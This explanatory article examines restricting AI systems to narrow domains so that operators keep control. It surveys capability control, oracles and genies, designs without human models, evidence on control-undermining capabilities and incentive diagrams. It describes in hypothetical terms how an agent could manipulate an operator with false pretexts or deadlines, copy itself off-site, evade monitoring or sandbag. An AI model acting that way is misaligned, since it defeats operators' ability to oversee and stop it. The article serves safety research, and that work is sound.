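# Restricting AI systems to narrow domains to keep human operators in control

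## What restricting an AI system to a narrow domain means

Narrow-domain restriction is a proposal in AI safety to keep people in charge of powerful AI systems by limiting each system to one field of tasks. The restricted system is meant to lack the abilities it would need to manipulate its operators or escape their control.

A biology laboratory might use two kinds of AI system. One is a protein-structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A scientist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program returns a three-dimensional shape with an estimate of how reliable the prediction is. The other is a general AI agent, a language model that plans multi-step tasks and carries them out with software tools. Asked for the same shape, the agent might search the literature, run AlphaFold and email the result to a colleague.

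AlphaFold could predict a wrong structure, which might waste months of a team's work. The agent could also be wrong about the protein, but it could do other kinds of harm too. It could write a convincing but false account of why it needs an administrator's password, or start a copy of itself on a machine that the laboratory doesn't run. AlphaFold has no means to persuade anyone or copy itself. Whether a given agent would do these things is a separate question from whether it can.

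The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system, gives it tasks and can stop it (in this case, the laboratory). A capability is something the system can do, while a permission is an action, tool or data source that the operator allows it to use. The two often differ, as when an agent that writes fluent email has no mail account. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Manipulation means changing what people believe, want or do by bypassing their judgement, for example with an invented deadline. Giving a sound argument for a different experiment is not manipulation. Escape means acting outside the limits the operator set, or where the operator can no longer stop the system.

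A confined AI system could escape by manipulating people. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) has a formal model of a confined system that answers questions over a single channel. The model assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually lead a person who reads it to release the system. The paper also mentions informal games in which one player, in the role of the AI, tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These games are anecdotes about people and don't measure what machines can do, but they suggest that human gatekeepers can be persuaded. A system could also escape through a flaw in the software that confines it, without persuading anyone.

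### Capability control and motivation selection

The usual classification of ways to make AI safe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about AI that far surpasses people in practically every field. Bostrom distinguishes capability control, which makes a system safe by limiting what it can do, whatever its goals, from motivation selection, which makes a system safe by shaping its goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four methods of each kind.

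The capability-control methods are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Boxing contains the system physically or informationally, with a few approved openings. Under an incentive scheme, people control some reward the system depends on. Stunting limits the system's abilities, for instance by running it on inferior hardware or feeding it inferior data. A tripwire is a test that shuts the system down if it exceeds a set limit. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes difficulties with most of these methods. A box with no openings is useless, and small interactions with the outside are hard to eliminate. A stunted system has to be weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be worth running, and a strong system might infer a great deal from little information.

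Motivation selection covers direct specification (programming in ethical rules), domesticity (limiting the scope of the system's goals), indirect normativity (giving the system a procedure for finding better moral rules) and augmentation (starting from an already benign mind, such as a human one).

Restricting an AI system to a narrow domain is mostly a form of stunting, since a system with information only about proteins lacks most of what a mind has. But cutting off an agent's email is boxing, and giving a system a goal that only proteins can satisfy is domesticity. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) quotes Bostrom's description of domesticity as a motivation system that severely limits "the scope of the agent's ambitions and activities". The proposal therefore draws on three of Bostrom's eight methods and includes both capability control (stunting and boxing) and motivation selection (domesticity).

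The main attraction of restricting a system to a narrow domain is that it limits the system's capabilities, so nobody has to know what the system aims at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that capabilities alone don't produce a loss of control, because the system must also have a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with human intentions, or a person must direct it to do so. Motivation selection tries to shape that propensity, which is hard to observe. If the system lacks the capability, mistakes about its propensity matter much less.

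According to John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom holds that either kind of control has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose any limit afterwards.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligence, even with perfect control strategies. A program could run an arbitrary computation and then harm people if the computation finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such a program does harm could also tell whether any computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every case. This rules out a universal checker, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers formally verify software for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs,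 such as train scheduling. Advocates of narrow systems rely on these restricted classes. Alfonseca and colleagues set the approach aside because a superintelligence takes the state of the world as its input, and because people want to use it against epidemics, poverty and climate change.

### Four places where the limit can sit

"Narrow" can describe several different things about a system, and people who use the word often don't specify which. Suppose a university laboratory wants an AI system to propose candidates for an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic.

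The laboratory could limit what the system knows. Its developers would train it on protein sequences, structures and reaction data, and leave out everything else, including novels, psychology texts and manuals for network administrators. The system would never have processed a sentence of English, so it would lack the language to persuade people. Developers can also start from a general model and try to remove knowledge through further training, known as unlearning.

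A restriction could limit the system's skills. A model may contain a lot of information about laboratories and still be unable to make a forty-step plan, write working code or learn a new task once training ends. To limit skills, the laboratory might choose a design that only turns the description of a reaction into a ranked list of sequences. Knowledge and skill overlap, but planning isn't tied to a subject, so a system that can organise six months of enzyme experiments can probably organise work in other subjects.

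Developers can also restrict a system through their choice of the score it is trained to increase. If the score measures the proposed enzyme's activity on the plastic, the system has little to gain from influencing the staff, although someone still has to take the measurement. If it measures how pleased the laboratory's director is with the weekly report, influencing the director's mood becomes part of the task. Developers can also cap the score, so that any enzyme above a given activity gets full marks and further effort does not raise the score.

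Training an AI system on a narrow task doesn't guarantee a narrow system. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, which is about as narrow a task as one could devise. Yet the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that calling them narrow AI is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different capabilities. GPT-4 gained abilities from this kind of training that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. The range of the training data matters at least as much as the task the system is scored on.

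Finally, the laboratory could limit what the system can access. It could provide a read-only copy of a protein database and one folder for results, but withhold internet access, email and the account with the company that synthesises DNA. These permissions leave the system itself unchanged.

Each of these limits restricts something different, so one can't replace another. A general agent with the strictest permissions can still leave a persuasive note in the results folder, while a protein-only model with an email account could send only sequences. Some limits are also easier to undo than others. An administrator can widen permissions in a minute, and will have reasons to on a busy day because internet access would speed up the work. Adding a missing body of knowledge takes data and training. Merely instructing a general agent to stick to enzymes is weaker than any of the four limits, because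 it leaves the agent's knowledge, skills, training objective and permissions unchanged.

A narrow system can still be powerful. Aguirre compares narrow AI with conventional software in that its scope is predictable, though its results may not be. For example, a top chess program only plays chess, but it makes moves that no human could foresee.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Narrow systems are low in generality. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several leading AI companies, as the combination of all three at or above the level of the best humans. He sees the danger in that combination, so developers could make a system controllable by keeping any one of the three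 low. He wants them to build "Tool AI", systems that may be extremely capable but don't combine high levels of all three.

More than a hundred researchers, company staff and officials took up the scheme when they met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The report they published that July gives an example for each partial combination. AlphaFold has high intelligence in its one domain, but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy, but little intelligence or generality. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms any human driver would have high autonomy and high intelligence, but according to the report it would still pose a negligible risk of loss of control because its generality is low. Loss of control here means that an AI system operates outside human control and nobody has a clear way of getting control back.

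The argument for narrow systems depends heavily on that claim, which the report makes in one sentence without experimental support. (The report elsewhere places self-driving cars outside its scope because it deals with general-purpose AI.) The claim is still plausible, because the car's outputs are steering, acceleration and braking, and it is hard to see how any sequence of these could recruit an accomplice or copy the software to another computer. But the claim covers only loss of control. A superhuman driver with a rare fault could still kill people, and whoever commands a large fleet could use it to blockade a city. The claim also assumes that the car contains only a driving system. If the car also had a language model that chatted with passengers and bought things for them, it would no longer have low generality.

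The report also matches each property with a line of research. Developers can limit autonomy with sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can directly affect the world, and generality with unlearning. They can limit intelligence by choosing a system no more capable than the job requires, since many everyday requests, such as summaries and simple factual questions, don't need the strongest model.

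Unlearning is only loosely related to restricting a system's generality. A system limited to enzymes lacks every other subject, while unlearning removes one hazardous subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, from a model that keeps everything else. That model may be much less useful to someone who wants a weapon, but no less able to deceive its operator. The effect of either restriction on manipulation and escape depends on whether the system lacks language, planning, computer security and knowledge of people.

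Limiting a system's autonomy has a different weakness, which is that people can undo the limit after training. Aguirre describes how developers greatly extend what a finished model does by connecting it to tools and to software that feeds its outputs back in as inputs. A general model that only answers questions can later become the core of an agent. Generality comes from training, so a lack of it should be harder to reverse, although that depends on how the developers made the system narrow.

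### How the idea developed

Early proposals limited the system's contact with the world rather than its knowledge or intelligence. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this restricted design presents considerable difficulties. An oracle can cover any range of subjects. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that essentially any AGI becomes an oracle if its builders constrain how it interacts with the real world. It adds that boxing may fail against a highly intelligent system but still be useful for more limited ones. Some researchers restricted the oracle's output further, for instance to yes-or-no answers. Oracles limited to a particular subject got much attention only later. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle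 AI* (2017) treats existing mathematical software as a real, limited oracle from which researchers could learn.

Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to a person. Like the oracle, his tool could in principle cover every subject, but it would not act on its conclusions.

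Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on aligning AI with human values, argued for limiting the orders an AI system is given. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, describes a system that follows a series of human commands, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can stop to ask its users questions, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its builders have to explain to it what curing cancer without side effects means, which is hard, but probably not as hard as explaining everything people value. The page describes the reduction in difficulty as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One subtype, the "behaviorist genie", has great understanding of the material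 world but little or no ability to model human minds. Of these early designs, it is the closest to domain restriction in the sense used here.

In the discussion below the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical, particularly once those people need AI advisers that also depend on people for such decisions. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would say if asked. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie that makes a burrito with few side effects, and reports the large ones it expects, is probably a lot easier to build than a reliable predictor of human wishes. They disagreed about engineering difficulty, and neither had a system to test. Christiano's alternative has a drawback for anyone trying to prevent manipulation, because a system that predicts its operator's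 answers needs a good model of its operator.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler shifted attention from single AI systems to collections of them by describing general ability as the combined result of many narrow AI services.

By 2025 general-purpose systems were in everyday use, and the idea became a political campaign. Aguirre's March 2025 essay calls for legal caps on the computing power used for AI, and for strict liability for harms from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with safe harbours for more limited ones. In 2026 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar case at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul. According to Việt Nam News (2026), he argued that a general agent can fail in many more ways than a narrow system, which usually fails within its own task. He also argued that narrow tools could still deliver much of the financial and scientific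 benefit of AI, citing protein folding as an example, and that people who give an agent their email, banking and passwords are probably making a mistake.

Aguirre and Yampolskiy propose slightly different restrictions. Yampolskiy wants tools for specific problems. Aguirre's definition of Tool AI allows human-competitive general-purpose AI as a component if control is guaranteed, so a broad assistant with little autonomy would qualify. A law based on Aguirre's definition would therefore permit some systems that Yampolskiy's restriction would exclude.

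### The two claims

The case for narrow systems rests on the claim that restriction reduces the risk of manipulation and escape, because both take abilities that a domain like protein structure doesn't require. The claim could be false if a system manipulates people despite its narrow domain, or if the restriction doesn't hold and the missing ability is still there or can be restored with a little effort.

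If the restriction works, the results depend on the operator. The 2017 paper on computer algebra describes an oracle's users as its only means of influencing the world. The good or harm its answers do therefore depends on what those people ask, how well they judge the replies and what they want them for. A system that can't overrule its operator can't stop a careless or malicious one. Arbital calls this moral hazard and considers it the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed system. The temptation to misuse the system lasts as long as anyone uses a genie, whereas with a sovereign it falls mainly on the developers while they build it.

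People can use a narrow AI system to harm others, which advocates of narrow tools sometimes overlook. Yampolskiy told his audience that a narrow tool someone chooses to use "doesn't harm other people", and that governments should therefore regulate such tools as little as possible. He is right about a chess program, but somebody could use an equally narrow protein-design program to look for a toxin. Operators can also remove the limits on a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons why a person might try to undermine human control of an AI system, including malice, a belief that less human control would be better, and emotional attachment to the system. It describes the prevalence of such motives as highly uncertain.

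## Why a narrower system should be less able to manipulate or escape

An AI system needs several abilities at once to manipulate its operator, and some others to escape. Most domains don't require all of them. If developers leave out an ability that a plan depends on, the plan fails, however capable the system is otherwise. The restriction adds less safety when the domain itself requires the dangerous abilities, or when the system could manipulate or escape in other ways that don't need the missing one.

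### What manipulation requires

Suppose the laboratory from the enzyme example runs a general agent, and training has left the agent with a goal that internet access would help it achieve. Only the laboratory's director can grant that access. The agent needs four things to manipulate her into granting it.

To manipulate the director, the agent needs a human model, an internal representation of how people think and react. With it, the agent can predict that she will turn down a plain request but approve almost anything on the night before a grant deadline. The agent also needs a channel that reaches her, such as a chat window or the weekly report. It needs a reason to influence her, which requires that her decision affect what it pursues. (Incentive diagrams, one of the formal models in the next section, make this precise.) Finally, it needs what researchers call situational awareness, in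 this case some knowledge that it is a program running under limits that a person set and can lift.

An agent without a model of humans can still send messages, but it can't tell which would work. Without a channel to people, it can't deliver even its best message. An agent with no reason to influence the director gains nothing by doing so, and one without situational awareness can't form a plan to do so, because the plan concerns the agent itself.

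A model that has only ever processed protein sequences and reaction data lacks a model of humans and awareness of its own situation. It still has a channel of influence because a scientist reads its list of candidates, and a badly chosen score could even give it an incentive to influence her. But a system that has no information about her existence can make little use of either. Permissions can narrow the channel but, as with Bostrom's boxes, can't close it without making the system useless.

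Leaving an ability out reduces the risk more than weakening it does. Suppose a system has each of the four abilities with probability one half. If they were independent, it would have all four in one case in sixteen. In a general language model, the human model and situational awareness come from the same training text, so the system probably has both or neither, which raises the chance to one in eight. Removing some of that text lowers the chance a little. Training on data that contains nothing about people lowers it to zero, regardless of the other three abilities.

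This reasoning applies only to deliberate manipulation. A program that tries thousands of messages and repeats the ones that get clicks can change what people do without any plan, and its model of people may be just a table of response rates. Some narrow systems that recommend content work roughly like this.

### What escape requires

An agent can escape by persuading someone to let it out, which takes the same four things, or it can escape through software. To copy itself to an outside computer, it has to find the files that contain it, get past whatever protects them, and obtain a machine powerful enough to run them, which usually takes money or a break-in. Then it has to start the copy and keep it running while the operator looks for it. These steps involve little contact with people, so a system that knew nothing about psychology could complete them if it were good enough with computers.

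The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls abilities of this kind control-undermining capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* restates the list, which includes agency (autonomous action and planning), oversight evasion, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing resources, cyber attacks, and AI research and development. The table compares two hypothetical narrow systems against this list. The entries are inferences from what each system would learn in training, and nobody has tested either one.

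| Capability | Model trained only on protein and reaction data | System trained to find flaws in software |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Absent: it returns a list and stops | Likely, since confirming a flaw takes many steps |
| Oversight evasion | Absent | Partial: it may learn to avoid monitoring software, but not a suspicious person |
| Persuasion | Absent | Weak, unless its training included ordinary prose |
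| Acquiring money and computing resources | Absent | It could seize machines, while earning money takes other skills |
| Cyber attacks | Absent | Present, because this is its domain |
| AI research and development | Absent | Partial, through its programming skill |

Both systems are narrow, but the second has most of the capabilities needed for escape through software. A restriction makes escape harder only if the domain overlaps little with the listed capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out systems with frontier-level offensive cyber skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous study because they could power fully autonomous cyber agents.

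*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) sorts the warning signs differently, into motives such as self-preservation and power-seeking, operational capabilities such as cyber attacks, and behaviours that weaken outside control, such as deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Limiting a system's knowledge and skills reduces its operational capabilities and its means of weakening control, but does little to change its motives, which depend more on the score the system learns to increase.

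Researchers don't know how far present systems have these abilities. The Singapore report repeats the judgement that evidence for all six is growing, but that current levels are too low for a loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 of the studies behind such judgements, covering models up to mid-2025. They rated how well each study measured any of eight properties that threat models describe as necessary for loss of control. Three authors independently rated whether each test measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and would produce results that carry over to real use.

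Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties, including persuasion, strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. They rated situational awareness as weakly implausible because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised text. There were only two studies of self-replication, and their results conflicted, so Uuk and colleagues called the evidence speculative. No study scored highly on whether its result would carry over to real use.

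Their review also leaves out how the properties combine, which the argument for narrow systems depends on. No researcher in these studies removed one ability from a capable agent and measured whether the whole plan then failed. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a realistic test of self-replication would itself be dangerous. That difficulty favours narrow systems to some extent, because the training data of a model that knows only proteins already gives developers good reason to think it lacks the ability, and they don't have to rely on a test.

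### The same work with fewer dangerous skills

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worried most about systems that outperform the best humans at some task that confers power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. Developers might still keep such a system's competence narrow. Carlsmith wrote that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy, "seems much less dangerous" and would be about as useful for curing cancer.

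He gives two reasons why limited capability helps. People can more easily predict and correct a less capable system. It also has a harder time getting and keeping power, so cooperating with people becomes its better option, even if its goals differ from theirs.

Carlsmith's example of a contractor called Bob shows how an agent's skills affect whether restrictions on it work. Bob's employer pays him for his work but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing. If Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account without his employer noticing. If he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. Similarly, in the enzyme laboratory, the better the system is at getting around a rule against internet access, the less reliable the rule is. A system that keeps learning while in use could also acquire the missing skill later,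 so Carlsmith thinks systems whose internal settings stay fixed are easier to control.

He considers specialisation only a partial answer. General systems adapt better when a factory changes its product, and one broad system can be cheaper to build and store than many narrow ones. For a task such as designing a railway, there may be too little data to train a specialised system directly, so developers might have to start with a general model. He also expects strong pressure to make leading systems more capable, which could make a method that relies on weak systems obsolete. Some specialised systems are also dangerous. One that is good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one skilled in science could design a new virus.

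That last case is relevant to the cancer example, because removing hacking and persuasion from a biology system blocks two routes to loss of control but does not prevent any harm that biology itself makes possible. The claim about usefulness is also a judgement that no measurement supports. It is more convincing for the parts of cancer research that resemble a search through molecules than for those that involve persuading people, such as recruiting patients and getting approval from a hospital's ethics board.

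*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer some outcomes over others, and intelligence is its knowledge and its ability to reason with that knowledge. The paper claims that a system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, so eliminating any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

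A narrow agent has reduced intelligence. Developers can build one by training it on a limited dataset, or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller system to reproduce the general model's performance on one task. Bengio and colleagues suggest also limiting the actions available to the agent, so that a driving system can only drive and a drug-discovery system can only operate its laboratory apparatus. A separate AI without goals of its own could also check each proposed action for likely harm. Bengio and colleagues think such agents "might be operated safely" if their limitations make the remaining risk small enough, but warn that several narrow systems could collude.

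Their preferred design, Scientist AI, keeps broad knowledge, including knowledge of how people behave, but removes the goals. It only estimates how probable an answer is. They also restrict its affordances, even though they hold that removing one pillar of agency would be enough, because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure may fail. The same caution applies to narrow agents, because limiting a system's intelligence to one domain weakens that pillar without removing it, and so gives less assurance than removing it would.

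### Keeping a system easy to stop

Bounded AI, a 2025 idea, adds a reason to stay narrow that doesn't depend on removing every dangerous ability. Its advocates look for systems capable enough in some domain to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence, but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe that nobody can interrupt. They would let the system plan and act within that domain.

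An AI system can have effects both inside and outside its domain. For both, the operator needs some limit on how large the effects can get and some way of stopping them. The larger the possible effects, or the less certain their size, the stronger the assurance must be that the operator can stop them. Effects outside the domain need the tighter limit because the operator has less control there.

The argument assumes that operators will notice a system's effects before they become unacceptable, and that they can still act once they notice. This is reasonable for an enzyme system that orders the wrong chemicals, because staff can see the orders in the accounts and cancel them. The assumption fails if the system can deceive those staff, or if it can copy itself, because the copies keep running after the original is stopped. A system therefore stays interruptible only if it lacks the skills to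 hide or spread. If it lacks them, the operator has a margin for error, because they can stop the system even after it has started doing damage.

The limits also have to cover the whole product, because tools can give a finished model new abilities, as Aguirre pointed out, and a program that monitors its reasoning can remove some. The operator has to understand the domain well enough to know what damage is possible in it, so the approach is less suited to poorly understood fields with large potential harms, such as automated AI safety research. In other fields, the useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate. For example, a psychotherapy system has to understand people to help them, so it can't be limited by excluding knowledge of people.

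The unevenness of language models in early 2025 is weak support for the idea, though advocates partly relied on it. Some of those models answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Developers hadn't created these gaps on purpose, and the next model may not have them. An operator can rely on a gap only if someone made it deliberately and can check that it is still there.

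### Designs that avoid human models

Some researchers have singled out the ability to model humans as the one to remove, because manipulation depends on it while much of science and engineering does not.

The earliest of these designs is Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, which is allowed to model minds only in ways its designers have approved in advance. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, this restriction would help prevent the system from manipulating its programmers. It would also make it harder for the system to improve itself, because it couldn't examine its own mind closely. The system would also be less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation could suffer (mindcrime). It might still be skilled enough with materials and technology to change the world's situation.

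The page describes two ways to build it. In the first, the system may modify itself, and it has to detect when a problem is turning into one about minds, then switch to an approved model that is too simple for manipulation. The system needs a test it can apply to everything it might consider. The test must have no loopholes, allow enough harmless computation for the system to work, and survive the system's changes to itself. In the second, the designers understand the whole algorithm, the system can't improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject it takes up, but never psychology. The second looks closer to ordinary engineering, though Arbital notes that it demands a great deal of successful vigilance. Either version would still need most of the work on making a system follow commands and accept correction.

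Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They are concerned with manipulation, but they begin with the problem of how to check a system's work.

In one example, an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look sensible each time. If the system has no model of humans, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim for designs that merely look good to people. If it does have one, it may have found designs that appeal to the reviewers more than they serve the passengers, in which case the review is no longer an independent check on the design.

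Suppose a system produces 100 designs, of which 50 are good, and all the good ones pass review. If bad designs pass only by accident, perhaps 5 of them get through, and a design that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being good (50 out of 55). If the system has learned what reviewers like, perhaps 40 of the bad ones get through, and the chance falls to 56 per cent (50 out of 90), even though the reviewers are just as careful. The numbers are invented, but Kumar and Garrabrant describe the same effect.

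They admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. A developer who rejects a bad-looking design will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the developer doesn't notice. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people redesign the system, whereas a system with a human model can search for whatever pleases the reviewers while it is working on the design.

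Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns programming mistakes. A developer might accidentally reverse the sign of an objective, making the system pursue the opposite of what was intended. Reversing a puzzle-solving objective would waste effort, but reversing a model of human preferences could be much worse. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activity or guess which loopholes its operators had overlooked. They describe human modelling as very close to manipulation in the space of possible designs. For example, an inspector examining the system's internal workings might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but she would find it much harder to tell whether the system is modelling her in order to help her or to deceive her.

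Under STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, developers would train a system purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't considering anything else. A system trained this way might never learn enough about people to trick them.

A system restricted to mathematics could still build another model that reasons about other things. Developers would therefore have to prevent any goal-directed search inside the system, or make sure that the search considers only the immediate task. Keeping people out of the system's domain should make this easier, since a system that represents agents in detail may become more agent-like itself. But such a system also can't help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, because that work is about people. It could speed up technological progress, including progress toward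 more advanced AI, without making that AI any safer.

AlphaFold shows that solving one hard scientific problem doesn't require a model of people. It is much less certain that developers can produce broad scientific reasoning without one, because they couldn't train on human writing, the most convenient source of examples of such reasoning.

### How people get back in

Avoiding human models is difficult because people choose the problems an AI works on and produce much of its data. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that designing a transit system requires some knowledge of its passengers, and that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. Defenders of the approach answer that it matters how much the system learns about people. For example, it can infer from a set of puzzles that their writer likes symmetry without learning how to frighten him. By the same reasoning,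 an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world should be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

This answer is convincing for protein sequences, because evolution produced them and humans mostly just chose which proteins to study. But it is weak for scientific papers, which scientists write to convince other scientists. A system trained on them would learn English and see many examples of persuasion, even if every paper were about chemistry. Developers who want to keep information about people out of the training data therefore have to restrict the form of the data as well as its subject.

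A system with no model of humans also can't work out what its operators want. Many methods for making AI follow human wishes build in such a model, for example by having the system learn to predict which results people approve of. Without one, operators have to write down the objective themselves, and they tend to forget things they care about. Keeping a system from modeling humans also makes it harder to supervise closely, because people who give feedback on its reasoning as well as its results can teach it much more about themselves.

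Designers can respond by choosing tasks that a machine or an instrument can score. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof, and an assay can measure how fast an enzyme breaks down plastic, without relying on anyone's approval. No such measure exists for the quality of a transit system. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether to use human models, because such models are worth doing very well or not at all. Much of the disagreement is about whether people will become good at inspecting a system's reasoning. Researchers who expect this will accept human models in order to supervise the system closely, while those who doubt it will prefer to avoid them.

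Even a well-chosen restriction may fail if the system models the forbidden subject under another description. Suppose the enzyme system also schedules experiments. Its records show that measurements from the third bench arrive late on Fridays, so it adds a variable for the delay. That variable is a crude model of the technician who works there, though no one would label it psychology. If the system can send requests to the bench, it can also learn which requests shorten the delay. Arbital raises this problem and calls for a reliable way to notice when the system is modelling something that people partly influence, which in a laboratory includes nearly everything.

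Human monitors could approve each new subject, but Arbital points out that they couldn't keep up with a system that tried to take up a new human-modelling subject every second. The safeguard works best when the system can't take up new subjects because its training has ended and it keeps no record of earlier work. The laboratory would then need another way to do its scheduling.

One commenter on the page doubted that the approach deserved much attention, and thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine a system that is under control until it starts to think about people. Such a system, the commenter argued, must have a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in another way. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about programming mistakes partly answers this objection. If developers can't be sure of finding the fault,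 they are better off when the faulty system knows little about them. But this helps only against harm the system would do through people, and a system with the same fault and strong computer skills could still escape through software.

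## Formal models of restricted agents

An agent in the enzyme laboratory has a reason to influence the director only if her decision affects its score, but developers can easily overlook such a connection in a system with many parts. Researchers have used mathematical models of simplified agents to prove when a restriction removes the reason to manipulate people or escape. Their results are exact, but the modeled agents are much simpler than any real system, so whether the results apply in practice depends on what each model leaves out.

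### Incentive diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. One node is the agent's decision, and at least one is a utility node, which holds the score the agent maximises. The other nodes are facts about the world, such as a user's opinions.

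An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence something because doing so raises the score. Everitt and colleagues define it exactly by imagining that an agent already following its best policy could make one extra choice, which changes only a single variable X. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if that choice would change the expected score under every best policy.

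They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the utility. Both parts of the path are required. The temperature of the room may affect an enzyme's measured activity, but a system that only writes lists can't change the temperature. The system can change the order of its list, but the order doesn't affect the measurements if the staff test every candidate.

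A diagram that contains the path admits the incentive, which means that some agents with that diagram have it, though others may not. If the path is missing, no agent with that diagram has the incentive, whatever numerical values the model uses. The test is therefore most useful for ruling an incentive out.

Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends a series of posts and is scored by the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. There is therefore a causal path from the system's decision through the user's opinions to the score. The system might score higher by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, for instance because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

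For example, suppose a system shows a user either two calm posts or two angry ones. The user clicks on each calm post 50 per cent of the time, and calm posts don't change their opinions. They click on the first angry post 40 per cent of the time, but it makes them angrier, so they click on the second 90 per cent of the time. Two calm posts get 1.0 clicks on average and two angry posts get 1.3. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows the angry posts, even though the user initially preferred calm ones.

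The designers can remove the path by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts. The second angry post now counts for 0.4, like the first, so the angry pair scores 0.8 and the calm pair still scores 1.0. Changing the user's opinions no longer affects the score. The system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it keeps recommending things the user likes.

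This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If the designers train it on people who have already read a long run of angry posts, the training data will reflect their changed opinions, and the path through the user's opinions will return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only post the system offered.

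Removing the incentive also doesn't stop the system from influencing the user. If the user had clicked on angry posts 60 per cent of the time from the start, the redesigned system would give the angry pair a score of 1.2 and show it. The user would still become angrier, but as a side effect, which the definition deliberately excludes.

The designers also need the right diagram. Suppose the enzyme system's score is the activity that an instrument measures. If the director picks which candidates to test, the diagram must include her choice, because it lies on a path from the list to the score. A persuasive note beside a promising candidate could raise the score by influencing that choice. The laboratory could remove this path by testing every candidate on the list. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, copes badly with relationships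 that change over time, and can't compare the strength of two incentives.

### Ignoring effects that pass through people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this approach to agents that act over many steps. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers don't want to specify which beliefs a recommender should promote, so the researchers try to remove any incentive for it to control those beliefs.

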